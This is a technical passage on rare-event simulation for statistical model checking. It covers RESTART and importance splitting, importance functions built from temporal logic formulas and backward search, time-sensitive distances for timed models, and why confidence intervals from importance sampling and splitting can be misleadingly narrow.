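Both algorithms spend much of their time on runs that fall all the way back to the dock. RESTART, which Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano described in 1991, ends most of these runs early. When a run climbs to level k, the program splits it into the original and cₖ − 1 copies. A copy ends as soon as it falls below the level where it started. The original continues, and the program splits it again if it climbs back up.

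A run at level k has weight 1/(c₁ · c₂ · … · cₖ). When the copies end below the level, the original regains its weight from before the split, so no probability is lost.

Suppose the program uses RESTART and splits every run into three at each position from 2 to 9 in the corridor. Each failure then counts as 3⁻⁸, and an original run and all its copies together take about 11 steps on average. The average would be 37 steps if the copies continued to the dock and the program split runs only the first time they reached a position. RESTART has the higher relative variance per original run, about 34 instead of 27, because repeated splits produce copies with more history in common. It still needs fewer steps here to reach a relative error of 10 percent, about 39,000 compared with 100,000. L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that neither method is better in all cases.

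A later variant lets copies survive until they have fallen j levels below the level where they started. Budde and Hartmanns, in *Replicating Restart with Prolonged Retrials*, tested it in two statistical model checkers. One test case was a pair of queues in series, where the long-run share of time in the rare states is 4.86×10⁻¹⁵. In modes, one of the two checkers, raising j from 0 to 1 reduced the number of simulations needed for a relative error of 0.5 percent from 2,542 to 1,859, but reduced the computing time only from 988 to 939 seconds. With j = 2 the time rose to 1,175 seconds because the copies lived longer. All these estimates were within about half a percent of the true value.

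Budde and Hartmanns also found that such a program is easy to implement incorrectly. The published description left open how to weight a copy that has fallen below its last split. They first interpreted it in a way that made some estimates slightly too low, and had to consult the original source code to find the mistake.

### Three experiments from 2013

Jegourel and colleagues tried the fixed-level algorithm on three models in 2013, with 1,000 runs per stage. They repeated each experiment many times to see how much the estimates varied.

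The first model is the chemical system from the cross-entropy experiments. The rare event is that the number of D molecules passes 460 within 3,000 steps. The first level, found by trial and error, was 390 molecules, and seven more followed at intervals of ten. One estimate took 8,000 runs, and the average over 1,000 estimates was 8.1×10⁻⁹. The stage probabilities were far from equal, falling after the first stage from 0.30 for the step from 390 to 400 molecules to 0.02 for the step from 450 to 460.

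Jegourel and colleagues also ran the adaptive algorithm on this model, keeping the best 100 runs each time. Its levels averaged 396, 414, 425, 434, 441, 447, 453 and 458 molecules, closer together where progress is harder. Its 1,000 repetitions gave an estimate of 1.4×10⁻⁸. They attribute the difference from 8.1×10⁻⁹ to chance, but the average of the 1,000 fixed-level estimates has a standard error of only about 0.4×10⁻⁹. Part of the difference may come from the definition of the event, which the paper gives both as more than 460 molecules and as at least 460. One molecule there changes the probability by a factor of about 1.5.

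In the second model, 100 philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs the chopsticks on both sides to eat, and makes random choices to avoid deadlock. The model has about 10⁹⁵ states, too many for numerical model checking. The rare event is that one particular philosopher eats and puts the chopsticks down within the first seven steps. The five levels are the stages of a meal: trying to eat, holding one chopstick, holding two, eating, and putting them down. The average estimate was 1.7×10⁻⁹. A rough calculation supports this value. The philosopher has to make at least five of the first seven moves at the table, which would have a probability of about 2.1×10⁻⁹ if all 100 philosophers were equally likely to make each move.

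The third model is the repair benchmark with twelve components, whose exact failure probability is 1.177×10⁻⁷. The importance function is the number of failed components, which gives eleven stages after the first failure. The average of 100 estimates was 1.34×10⁻⁷, about two standard errors too high. The stage probabilities fell from 0.73 to 0.02. If all eleven probabilities were 0.23, the variance formula would give a relative error of 19 percent instead of 29 percent. But the levels can't be made finer with this importance function, because it takes only whole-number values.

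Individual estimates varied much more than the formula predicts:

| | Chemical system | Philosophers | Repair benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per estimate | 8,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| Average estimate | 8.1×10⁻⁹ | 1.7×10⁻⁹ | 1.34×10⁻⁷ |
| Relative error from the formula | 34 percent | 64 percent | 29 percent |
| Observed relative error | 159 percent | 115 percent | 69 percent |
| Plain runs for the same observed error | 49 million | 450 million | 18 million |

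The formula assumes independent stages, but runs in the later stages often descend from the same few survivors. Even with this spread in the estimates, splitting needed at least a thousand times fewer runs than plain simulation. A single estimate for the chemical system gives little more than the order of magnitude. For a relative error of 10 percent, an engineer would have to average about 250 estimates, or 2 million runs in total.

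Smaller steps between levels can help. *Rare Event Simulation with Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, 2013) presents an adaptive run for 150 philosophers that kept about 85 percent of the simulations at each stage. It took about 96 stages and was 800 to 5,000 times faster than plain simulation.

### Splitting or importance sampling

Unlike importance sampling, splitting works even if the engineer does not know how often the robot's wheels slip, because it only needs a simulator that can resume from a given position. The fixed-level estimate is a product of proportions, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Its variance is therefore finite, unlike that of the importance sampling estimate in the corridor when the robot moved up with probability 0.9.

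Importance sampling with a good proposal is much more efficient than splitting, though. In the corridor, the swapped chain needed about 570 steps to reach a relative error of 10 percent, while RESTART needed 39,000. Importance sampling is also easier to run on many computers because its runs are independent. With splitting, the computers have to exchange states after every stage, and Jegourel and colleagues note that sending a state over a slow connection can take far longer than simulating a short run. They suggest running the whole algorithm separately on each machine and averaging the estimates, as long as each machine has enough runs to get from level to level.

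The simulator must also be able to save and restore everything that affects the rest of the run. This includes the policy's memory, if it has any, and the state of the property check, such as how much time is left. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, the simulator stores such a checkpoint whenever a run reaches a level. Copies are useful only if chance still affects what happens next. If all the randomness lies in the initial state, every copy repeats the run it came from.

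Splitting requires states between normal operation and failure that runs reach fairly often. *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) shows that the method's relative error is not bounded when the number of levels is fixed and each stage becomes improbable, as in highly reliable systems. The paper also shows that the levels have to follow the most likely path to failure. If most runs reach a level in states from which failure is unlikely, the estimate will usually be too low.

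The data store with three discs is an extreme case. It can lose data through two more disc failures in a row or through one controller failure, and each route has probability ε². The obvious level is "two discs down". With ε = 10⁻³ and 100,000 runs per stage, about 100 runs reach this level, and about 100 of the next 100,000 lose the data. Splitting therefore estimates the probability of the first route well.

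A controller failure, however, leads to data loss in a single step, with no state in between at which the program could stop and copy the run. Such a failure occurs in only about one experiment in ten, and in the other nine the estimate is close to ε², half the true value. When one does occur, about one in a hundred surviving runs has already lost the data, the program copies that run about a thousand times, and the estimate is more than five times too high. Balanced failure biasing needed only 200 runs for a relative error of 10 percent.

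## Deriving importance functions from the model and the property

Most models have no single number, like the robot's position in the corridor, that measures how close a run is to failure, so an engineer has to construct an importance function from the property, the model or both.

### What the function should rank

Jegourel and colleagues (2015) define the ideal importance function as one that gives one unfinished run a higher score than another exactly when the first is more likely to fail. Only the order of the scores matters, so in the corridor the position i and the failure probability h(i) are equally good because they put the states in the same order. At a minimum, a usable function must give a run the top score if and only if the run has failed.

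With a time limit of eleven steps, position is no longer an ideal importance function. A robot that climbs straight to position 5 gets there after four steps and reaches the ledge in time with probability 0.0019. The probability falls to 0.0010 if it arrives after six steps, and to 0 if it arrives after eight, when only three steps remain and the ledge is five away. About 21 percent of the runs that reach position 5 within the limit arrive too late to reach the ledge, but a program that scores runs only by position copies them as often as the others.

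A poor importance function increases the variance of the fixed-level estimate but does not bias it. Copying runs that can no longer fail wastes computing time. Giving a dangerous state a low score is worse, because the program then starts few runs from it and may miss a large part of the failure probability.

### Levels from the formula

Jegourel and colleagues showed in 2013 how to get levels from a temporal logic formula. The engineer writes a chain of properties in which each implies the one before it and the last is the failure itself. A run's score is the number of these properties it has satisfied so far. The score must never fall as the run gets longer. The property "the robot has reached position 7" meets this condition because it stays true even if the robot turns back.

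If the failure is a conjunction, such as "A and B and C", the chain can be "A", "A and B", "A and B and C". The engineer should prefer an order that makes the stage probabilities nearly equal. Suppose A has probability 0.01, B has probability 0.001, and both occur together with probability 10⁻⁴. Starting with A gives two stages with probability 0.01 each, while starting with B gives stages with probabilities 0.001 and 0.1.

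Many failures also involve a natural counter, such as the length of a queue, the number of molecules or the number of broken components. The levels are then increasing values of the counter.

Temporal operators preserve such chains. If b implies a, then "b at some moment within t" implies "a at some moment within t", and the same holds for "always", "next" and "until". The engineer can therefore weaken the statement inside an operator without changing the operator. In the repair benchmark, the failure is "not fully working until all twelve components are down". Replacing "all twelve" with "at least two", "at least three" and so on gives the eleven stages that Jegourel and colleagues used.

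A property of the form "always a up to time t" can also be divided by time, because a run has to satisfy a for the first 70 steps before it can do so for the first 140. The 2015 paper applied this to a protocol in which 20 processes make random choices until they have elected a leader. The rare event is that they have no leader after 420 steps, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁶. Dividing the property by time gives 20 levels with roughly equal probabilities, so each must be about one half.

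Dividing "eventually a within t" by time does not work in the same way. Suppose the property is "the robot reaches the ledge within 11 steps" and the lower level is "the robot reaches the ledge within 13 steps", which it implies. Copying runs at the lower level does not help them reach the next one. A run that reaches the ledge at step 13 has already missed the deadline of 11, and no continuation can change that, while a run that reaches the ledge at step 9 already satisfies both properties. Formally, the score would have to fall when the deadline passes, which the definition does not allow.

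Time can still help as a heuristic for defining further levels between the logical ones. In a version of the dining philosophers problem with 150 philosophers, the rare event is that one particular philosopher eats within 30 steps, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁶. The fixed-level algorithm used five logical levels, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 5.0×10⁻⁷. With an importance function that also favoured shorter runs, the adaptive algorithm used 109 levels and reduced the standard deviation to 2.1×10⁻⁷. Each estimate took 5.4 seconds instead of 1.7, so for equal computing time the variance fell by a factor of only about 1.8.

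### Observers

How close a run is to failure may depend on the progress of the property check as well as the state of the model. In the earlier example, "within 1,000 steps there begins a stretch of 50 steps during which the battery is nearly empty", a run 40 steps into such a stretch is much closer to satisfying the property than a run 5 steps in, even if the robot and its battery are in the same state. An importance function can use this difference only if it has access to the checker's internal counters.

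Jegourel and colleagues therefore turn each temporal operator into an observer, a small program that reads the states of a run as the simulator generates them. It outputs "true", "false" or "undecided". The observer for "a within k steps" counts steps and outputs "true" as soon as a holds, or "false" if the count reaches k first. In a nested formula, the outer observer takes the inner observer's output as its input. The engineer can use all the observers' variables in the importance function, but still has to write that function by hand.

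The program has to copy the observers' variables along with each run, so these variables should be small. A checker for arbitrary nested formulas may have to remember one truth value for every step within an inner time bound. Jegourel and colleagues avoid this by restricting the logic. For example, the engineer cannot use "and" or "or" to join two temporal operators inside another. Each observer then needs only a few counters, whose size grows with the logarithm of the time bound. The 2015 paper gives no proof that the observers are correct.

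In the reported experiments, splitting was more than a thousand times faster than plain simulation on the leader election, the philosophers and a system of ten interdependent counters. For the counters, the adaptive algorithm took 15 seconds, while plain simulation would have needed an estimated 7.5 hours to reach the same standard deviation.

### Backward search in the model

A program can also derive the importance function without help from the engineer. Carlos Budde, Pedro D'Argenio and Holger Hermanns published such a method in 2015. The program follows transitions backwards from the failure states to find each state's distance, which is the smallest number of transitions from that state to failure. A state's importance is the largest distance in the model minus the state's own distance.

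Searching the whole model requires storing all its states, which simulation is meant to avoid. The compositional version of the method therefore searches each component separately and combines the results. Ten components with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but only 30 local ones.

Suppose a cooling system has a main pump, which is working, worn or broken, and a backup pump, which is working or broken. The system fails when both are broken. The program searches backwards from "broken" and finds that a worn main pump is one step away and a working one is two steps away. The local importance of the main pump is therefore 0, 1 or 2, and that of the backup is 0 or 1.

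The failure condition determines how to combine these values:

- If all components have to break, the program adds their values, because each one brings the system closer to failure.
- If any one of them is enough, it takes the maximum, because only the component closest to breaking matters.

Using the maximum for the two pumps would give a system with only the main pump broken the same top score as a failed system, which violates the minimum requirement. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) lists similar rules for fault trees, diagrams that break a system failure down into combinations of component failures. If any k components have to fail, the program adds the k highest values. If two components have to fail in a given order, it adds the second component's value when the order is right and subtracts it when the order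 is wrong. The rules also rescale the values so that all components have the same maximum, which doubles the backup pump's value.

To compare the scores with the ideal ranking, suppose the main pump deteriorates by one stage at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the backup breaks at a rate of 0.01, and a separate repairer restores each pump to full working order at a rate of 1. A run ends when the system fails or both pumps work again. The last column shows the failure probabilities if the main pump deteriorates at a rate of 0.01 and the backup breaks at a rate of 0.1:

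| Main pump | Backup | Plain sum | Rescaled sum | Failure probability | With the two rates exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| worn | working | 1 | 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| working | broken | 1 | 2 | 0.0046 | 0.00006 |
| broken | working | 2 | 2 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |
| worn | broken | 2 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.0057 |
| broken | broken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With the original rates, the rescaled sum agrees with the ideal ranking except for one tie. With the exchanged rates, the scores stay the same because backward search counts transitions regardless of their likelihood. A system with only the main pump broken is now 16 times as likely to fail as one with a worn main pump and a broken backup, but has the lower score.

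This mistake makes the estimates unreliable. Suppose the program runs 1,000 simulations per stage from a fully working system, with levels at the rescaled scores 1 to 4. When it stops the runs at score 2, more than 900 of them have only the backup broken, which is nearly harmless. On average, only 0.8 have only the main pump broken, although runs that reach score 2 this way account for 43 percent of the failure probability. About 44 percent of experiments have no such runs, and their estimates average only 57 percent of the true value.

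### Choosing levels and splitting factors

A derived importance function can have dozens of values, and the program must select the ones at which to split runs. In the system of ten counters, scores went up to 99. With 500 runs per level, evenly spaced levels produced no failures until the last two were only about five points apart. Some trial and error led to levels at 80, 90, 95 and 99.

Most automatic methods replace this trial and error with a pilot simulation, which estimates the probability that a run at each importance value reaches the next, starting from the lowest. If three successive probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, for example, about half of the runs pass all three values. The method can then place one level after the third value and split each run that reaches it into two, which keeps the number of runs roughly constant.

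The statistical model checkers FIG and modes support this kind of automated splitting. The experiments below used modes, which is part of the Modest Toolset, a collection of verification tools.

### Why discrete distance ignores clocks

In many models, events occur when timers run out, and the time left on each timer can matter more than the number of events still needed for a failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a power supply that has a backup battery. The battery fails after 9.8 to 12 time units and takes at most 0.1 time units to replace, while the grid fails after 18 to 20 time units. The system fails if the grid fails while the battery is being replaced.

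At the start, backward search finds a distance of two events, a battery failure followed by a grid failure. This route is impossible because the first battery replacement is complete by time 12.1 and the grid cannot fail before time 18. The shortest possible route has four events: the battery fails, is replaced and fails again, and then the grid fails before the second replacement is complete. The second battery failure cannot happen before time 19.6, so this route requires two short battery lives and a long grid life.

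The time-sensitive method also searches backwards, but for each state it records which timer values allow a given route to failure, as limits on the timers and on the differences between them. At the start, the four-event route requires the grid timer to exceed the battery timer by at least 9.8. If the simulator draws 9.9 for the battery and 19.9 for the grid, the difference is 10, so the distance is 4. If it draws 9.9 and 18.4, the difference is only 8.5, and the shortest route still possible has 14 events.

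Dengler and colleagues tested the method on a fault tree with four components that have to fail in a particular order within 1,248 time units. The shortest route has ten events. From 318 million plain runs, which took 30 hours, they estimated the failure probability as 5.24×10⁻⁷. They then gave each method 30 minutes:

| Method | Estimate | Reported 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.8×10⁻⁷ | ± 3.6×10⁻⁷ |
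| Splitting, discrete distance | 7.1×10⁻⁷ | ± 7.0×10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, time-sensitive, search depth 10 | 4.3×10⁻⁷ | ± 1.4×10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, time-sensitive, search depth 22 | 11×10⁻⁷ | ± 4.6×10⁻⁷ |

The search depth is the number of events that the backward search covers. A depth of 10 reduced the margin to a fifth of that with discrete distance. A depth of 22 added levels that were irrelevant to this failure, so the program completed fewer than half as many runs. The interval at depth 22 also excludes the reference value. The smaller number of runs doesn't explain this, because it would only widen the interval, so the cause must be chance or the normal approximation used to compute the interval.

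### Redrawing timers and using the deadline

The time-sensitive function gives a high score only to runs whose timers all have suitable values, and such runs can be rare. Dengler and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by resampling. The simulator can redraw a running timer at any event without changing the probability of failure, as long as it draws from the timer's distribution given the time already elapsed. The importance function can then use the range of values each timer could still take. In the power supply, every run now starts at distance 4. The distance falls to 3 if the battery fails at time 9.9, but rises to 13 if it fails at time 11.5, because the short route is then no longer possible.

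The paper also treats the time left before the deadline as another timer. The backward search can then exclude routes that would take too long, and the simulator can stop a run as soon as it can no longer fail in time.

However, Dengler and colleagues prove that a time-sensitive function does not improve resampling if every timer can take any value from zero to infinity, as exponential and Weibull timers can. The timers can then still run out in any order and as quickly as necessary, so the function equals the discrete distance, which takes less computation.

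They tested these ideas on three systems, with 20 minutes for each method. The small fault tree is the one from 2025, whose timers all have upper and lower limits. The large fault tree has twelve components whose timers have no upper limit. In the third system, two queues in series have service times with limits, and the rare event is that the second queue overflows within 11 time units. The table shows the reported 95 percent margins as percentages of the estimates, for fixed-effort splitting with 15 runs per level:

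| Method | Small fault tree | Large fault tree | Two queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 25 | no failures seen | 114 |
| Discrete distance | 26 | 148 | 39 |
| Discrete distance, resampling | 15 | 4.2 | 32 |
| Time-sensitive | 5.7 | 83 | 6.9 |
| Time-sensitive, resampling | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Time-sensitive, deadline | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Time-sensitive, resampling and deadline | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

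For the small fault tree, splitting by discrete distance was no better than plain simulation. Combining all three ideas reduced the margin of error by a factor of about 45. Without them, the same reduction would take roughly 2,000 times as much computing time. For the large fault tree, most of the gain came from resampling, and once resampling was used, the time-sensitive function made no difference, as the theorem predicts. For the queues, resampling helped little, and with the deadline it did not help at all.

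Dengler and colleagues computed the discrete distance for the large fault tree by running a separate backward search in each half of the tree. They also tried a finer composition, which combines values gate by gate. With resampling and fixed effort, the finer composition widened the margin from 4.2 to 16 percent. But with RESTART and two-way splitting, it narrowed the margin from 19 to 8 percent, so the best importance function can depend on the splitting algorithm.

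Time-sensitive search can also be slow. For the small fault tree without a deadline, the full search did not finish within five minutes, although a search limited to twelve events took less than a second.

Some of the error margins for the large fault tree must be too narrow. The time-sensitive function with the deadline gave an estimate of 2.7×10⁻⁸ without resampling and 3.2×10⁻⁸ with it, a difference of about six standard errors. The reference value, 2.2×10⁻⁸ from twelve hours of plain simulation, is too imprecise to show which estimate is right, because at the speed of the 20-minute test those twelve hours would have produced only about 14 failures. RESTART with the deadline and without resampling gave 3.2×10⁻⁸ and 3.3×10⁻⁸, which suggests that the lower fixed-effort estimate is wrong.

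## When the reported confidence interval is wrong

The usual interval for an importance sampling estimate is p̂ ± 1.96 · s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation of the weighted results XᵢWᵢ. Its coverage is about 95 percent if the average of the n results is approximately normally distributed and s is close to the true standard deviation. However, p̂ and s come from the same runs. If the runs with the largest weights are so rare under the proposal that the simulator has produced none of them, the interval is both too narrow and centered on too low a value. Legay and colleagues call this "underestimated probability with overestimated confidence".

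This can happen even though the estimator is unbiased. Its expected value is an average over all the experiments the engineer could have run, in which a few estimates far above p balance the many below it.

### A proposal that makes almost every run fail

Suppose the robot in the corridor moves up with probability 0.99 at every position, instead of 0.75 as in the swapped chain. About 99 percent of runs now reach the ledge. A failing run with k detours, each consisting of one extra step down and one extra step up, has the weight

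W = (0.25/0.99)⁹ · [(0.25 · 0.75)/(0.99 · 0.01)]ᵏ ≈ 4.18×10⁻⁶ · 18.9ᵏ.

There is one route without a detour, 8 routes have one detour, 43 have two and 196 have three. Multiplying these numbers by the probability of each route gives the following shares:

| Detours | Share of the proposal's runs | Weight, as a multiple of p | Share of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4 percent | 0.12 | 11 percent |
| 1 | 7.2 percent | 2.3 | 17 percent |
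| 2 | 0.38 percent | 44 | 17 percent |
| 3 | 0.017 percent | 838 | 15 percent |
| 4 or more | 0.00075 percent | 16,000 or more | 40 percent |

The variance is infinite here, as it is whenever the probability of moving up is constant and greater than about 0.85. The contribution of the longer routes to the second moment grows by a factor of about 12.8 with each detour.

About 67 percent of 100-run batches have no run with two or more detours. Such a batch typically has 92 failing runs without a detour, 7 with one detour, and one run that docks. Its estimate is 9.4×10⁻⁶, with an interval from 5.6×10⁻⁶ to 1.3×10⁻⁵, while the true value p is 3.39×10⁻⁵. Half of all batches give an estimate below about a third of p. The interval contains p only if the batch includes a run with at least two detours, so its coverage is about 33 percent.

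With 10,000 runs, the coverage falls to about 22 percent. The typical estimate rises to about 0.6p, but the interval narrows faster than the estimate approaches p. Runs with up to seven detours account for 90 percent of p, but the proposal produces a run with seven detours only about once in 2.5 billion runs.

### A missed route to failure

An interval can also be wrong when the variance is finite. Suppose a system can fail by a main route with probability 9×10⁻⁶ or by a side route with probability 10⁻⁶, so p is 10⁻⁵. An engineer knows only about the side route and chooses a proposal that gives that route probability 0.5. The main route gets probability 10⁻⁵, slightly more than in the original system. The weights are 2×10⁻⁶ for the side route and 0.9 for the main route.

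In 99 percent of batches of 1,000 runs, no run takes the main route. About 500 runs take the side route, all with the same weight, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁶ and the confidence interval runs from 0.94×10⁻⁶ to 1.06×10⁻⁶. The estimated relative error is 3 percent, but the estimate is only a tenth of the true probability p. Most of the remaining batches contain one run on the main route, which raises the estimate to about 9×10⁻⁴, or 90 times p. The true relative error for 1,000 runs is about 900 percent, only slightly better than the 1,000 percent for plain simulation.

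Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, show how an interval can become tight just as it becomes wrong. Their system has four components of two types, and its failure probability is about 2ε², with two dominant routes. Like the data store with three discs, it is unbalanced, and they use simple failure biasing. They simulated 10,000 runs for each value of ε, with the same random numbers each time:

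| ε | True value, approximately | Estimate | Reported 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2×10⁻⁴ | 2.03×10⁻⁴ | 11 percent |
| 10⁻³ | 2×10⁻⁶ | 2.37×10⁻⁶ | 34 percent |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 8×10⁻⁸ | 6.48×10⁻⁸ | 76 percent |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻⁸ | 0.995×10⁻⁸ | 1.5 percent |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻¹² | 0.995×10⁻¹² | 1.5 percent |

As ε falls, fewer runs take one of the two routes, and the margin grows. At ε = 10⁻⁴, none of the 10,000 runs takes that route. The estimate drops to half the true value, and the margin falls to 1.5 percent and stays there. The method has bounded relative error for a system without the missing route, and an engineer who saw only the last two rows would wrongly conclude that the same holds for the full system. *Robustness Properties and Confidence Interval Reliability Issues* (Glynn, Rubino and Tuffin, 2009) is a book chapter on the reliability of such intervals.

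### How many runs importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) argue in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the variance is a poor guide to the number of runs needed. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D that the cross-entropy method minimises. Under a condition that often holds in large systems, about eᴰ runs are necessary and sufficient to estimate p with a small relative error. With far fewer runs, the estimate is unlikely to reach a fixed fraction of p, such as 90 percent.

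The condition is that ln(W/p) varies little among the failing runs of the original system, compared with its mean D. More exactly, if n = eᴰ⁺ᵗ with t ≥ 0, the expected relative distance |p̂/p − 1| is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 · √Pr[ln(W/p) > D + t/2],

where Pr refers to those failing runs.

By this measure, an estimate can be accurate even when its variance is infinite, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also points out. If the robot moves up with probability 0.86, the variance is infinite, but eᴰ is only about 2, and a batch of 1,000 runs typically misses p by about 5 percent.

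When the logarithms vary a lot, eᴰ can be misleading. In the example with a main route and a side route, ln(W/p) is 11.4 for the main route and −1.6 for the side route. The average, weighted by the routes' shares of p, is D = 10.1, so eᴰ is about 24,500. But a batch of 24,500 runs has only a 22 percent chance of containing at least one run on the main route.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a simple condition. Over a sequence of problems, for example with p tending to 0, p̂/p tends to 1 if and only if W/(np) tends to 0 for a failing run drawn from the original system. So n has to be much larger than W/p for nearly all such runs. In the two-route example, 90 percent of these runs take the main route, where W/p is 90,000, so the engineer needs many times 90,000 runs.

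Both results explain why intervals fail, but an engineer can rarely use them to choose n. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that computing D requires detailed knowledge of the distribution the engineer is trying to learn about.

### What diagnostics can detect

A common practice is to stop sampling when the estimated variance of p̂ falls below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this criterion is unsound in principle. For any tolerance, there is a number of samples, the same for every problem, by which the criterion will probably have been met, although some problems need arbitrarily more samples. Their upper bound on this number is about 2×10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem has no direct practical use. They also do not prove the result for criteria that divide the estimated variance by the square of the estimate.

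In their numerical example, they draw the number of successes in 100 trials with success probability 0.5, and use weights to estimate the total probability of all outcomes when the success probability is 0.7. The correct answer is 1. Their formula gives a required sample size of about 3,700, with a wide margin of uncertainty, while a calculation based on the variance gives about 2.8 million. The estimated standard deviation is fairly small from the start, even where the actual error is large.

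Many programs report the effective sample size,

(ΣXᵢWᵢ)² / Σ(XᵢWᵢ)².

The effective sample size equals n if all the weighted results are the same and approaches 1 if a single run dominates. It is n/(1 + v), where v is the estimated relative variance of one run, so it contains the same information as the reported standard error. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes its link to the χ²-divergence, another measure of how far the proposal is from the target distribution. Here that divergence equals the true relative variance.

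Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different test based on the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights. The engineer averages this share over many batches of size n and accepts n if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. The repeated batches require more computation, but Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small share is necessary for convergence. They expect it to be sufficient in many natural examples.

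Both diagnostics give a warning in the corridor when the robot moves up with probability 0.99. In the typical batch of 100 runs above, the effective sample size is 19 and the largest weight is 8 percent of the total. In a typical batch of 10,000 runs, these figures are about 26 and about 14 percent. An engineer should not trust the interval when a hundred times as many runs barely increase the effective sample size.

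Neither diagnostic detects the missed route. With 500 equal weights, the effective sample size is 500, although the true relative variance implies a value of 0.012. The largest weight is 0.2 percent of the total, well below the threshold. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which a single outcome carries about half of the total but the proposal almost never draws it. Another common check is whether the average weight of all runs, failing or not, is close to 1. This check does not detect the problem either, because the main route contributes only 9×10⁻⁶ to that average.

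Repeating the batch is hardly a better test. There is about a 90 percent chance that ten batches of 1,000 runs all miss the main route, and their estimates are then close to each other but wrong. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the main route at least once. Using a different proposal is a better test, as long as it doesn't also sample that route too rarely.

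### When the normal approximation holds

L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than p itself, so even a method with bounded relative error may not give a reliable interval.

Tuffin (1999) therefore studied a stronger property in *Bounded normal approximation in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems*. A method has bounded normal approximation if the error from treating the average of n results as normal is at most a constant times 1/√n, with the same constant however small the failure rates become. Tuffin gave necessary and sufficient conditions for this property in reliability models.

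L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that, for these models, bounded normal approximation implies that the runs that contribute most to the second moment are not rare under the proposal. This in turn implies bounded relative error, which implies that the runs that contribute most to p are not rare under the proposal. None of these implications holds in reverse. In the missed-route case, even the last and weakest property fails, because the main route provides 90 percent of p and is rare under the proposal.

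These properties describe what happens as failures become rarer, so they do not guarantee 95 percent coverage for a particular model and number of runs. In one experiment in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, nominal 95 percent intervals from an asymptotically efficient estimator covered the true value only 86 percent of the time. Wider intervals in the same set of experiments had coverage near 99 percent.

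### Shared ancestors in importance splitting

Importance splitting has no weights that can explode, but its intervals can fail for other reasons. Jegourel and colleagues use the interval from

p̂ / (1 + 1.96 · σ/√N) to p̂ / (1 − 1.96 · σ/√N),

where N is the number of runs per stage and σ² is the sum of (1 − γₖ)/γₖ over all stages. This value of σ² is only a lower bound when the stages are dependent. They note the problem but assume for simplicity that the dependence is negligible.

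In the chemical system, about 35 of the 1,000 runs that started at 440 molecules of D reached 450. All 1,000 runs of the last stage therefore descended from about 35 states, which had common ancestors. If these states were unusually favourable, for example because many C molecules were left, all their descendants shared the advantage. This helps explain why individual estimates varied so much more than the formula predicted.

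The interval for this system runs from 5×10⁻⁹ to 2.4×10⁻⁸ around the average estimate. If the estimates are lognormally distributed with the observed spread, such intervals contain the true value only about half the time. For the dining philosophers, 1.96 · σ/√N is 1.25, so the formula gives a negative upper bound.

Splitting can miss a route to failure too, as it usually did with the controller failure in the data store. In nine out of ten experiments, no controller failure occurs, and the formula gives a relative error of about 14 percent and a confidence interval whose upper end is near 1.4ε², well below the true value of 2ε².

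### Bias and extinction

The adaptive splitting algorithm also has a bias, because it uses the same runs to choose the levels and to estimate p. On average it overestimates p. If the algorithm keeps a share γ₀ of the N runs in each of M full stages, the relative bias for large N is about

(M/N) · (1 − γ₀)/γ₀.

Under some regularity conditions, dividing the estimate by 1 plus this quantity removes the bias to leading order. With eight full stages, 1,000 runs and γ₀ = 0.1, the bias is 7.2 percent. The relative error from those stages is the square root of the same quantity, about 27 percent, so Jegourel and colleagues consider the bias negligible for a single estimate. They add that an overestimate may be acceptable when the event is a critical failure.

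Extinction occurs when no run reaches the next level. The estimate is then 0, and the formula for σ divides by zero, so it gives no interval. In the corridor with a level at every position, extinction is practically impossible with 100 runs per stage but happens in 19 percent of experiments with 10 runs per stage.

The fixed-level estimate is unbiased only if the average includes the zeros from these experiments. Discarding the experiments as failures would make the average in the corridor with 10 runs per stage 23 percent too high.

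### Repeating the whole experiment

When runs share ancestors, the best simple remedy is to repeat the whole splitting algorithm several times with independent random numbers, average the estimates, and compute the interval from the spread between them. Runs within one repetition may depend on each other in any way, because the repetitions are independent. With importance sampling, the runs are already independent, so the spread between batches measures the same variance as the spread between runs.

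Repetition need not cost much precision. For the corridor, three ways of dividing a total of 9,000 runs give the following results:

| Repetitions | Runs per stage in each | Relative error of the average | Repetitions with an estimate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14.0 percent | practically none |
| 10 | 100 | 14.5 percent | practically none |
| 100 | 10 | 22 percent | 19 percent |

Ten repetitions are almost free, while a hundred are wasteful. In models with less favourable levels the limit comes sooner.

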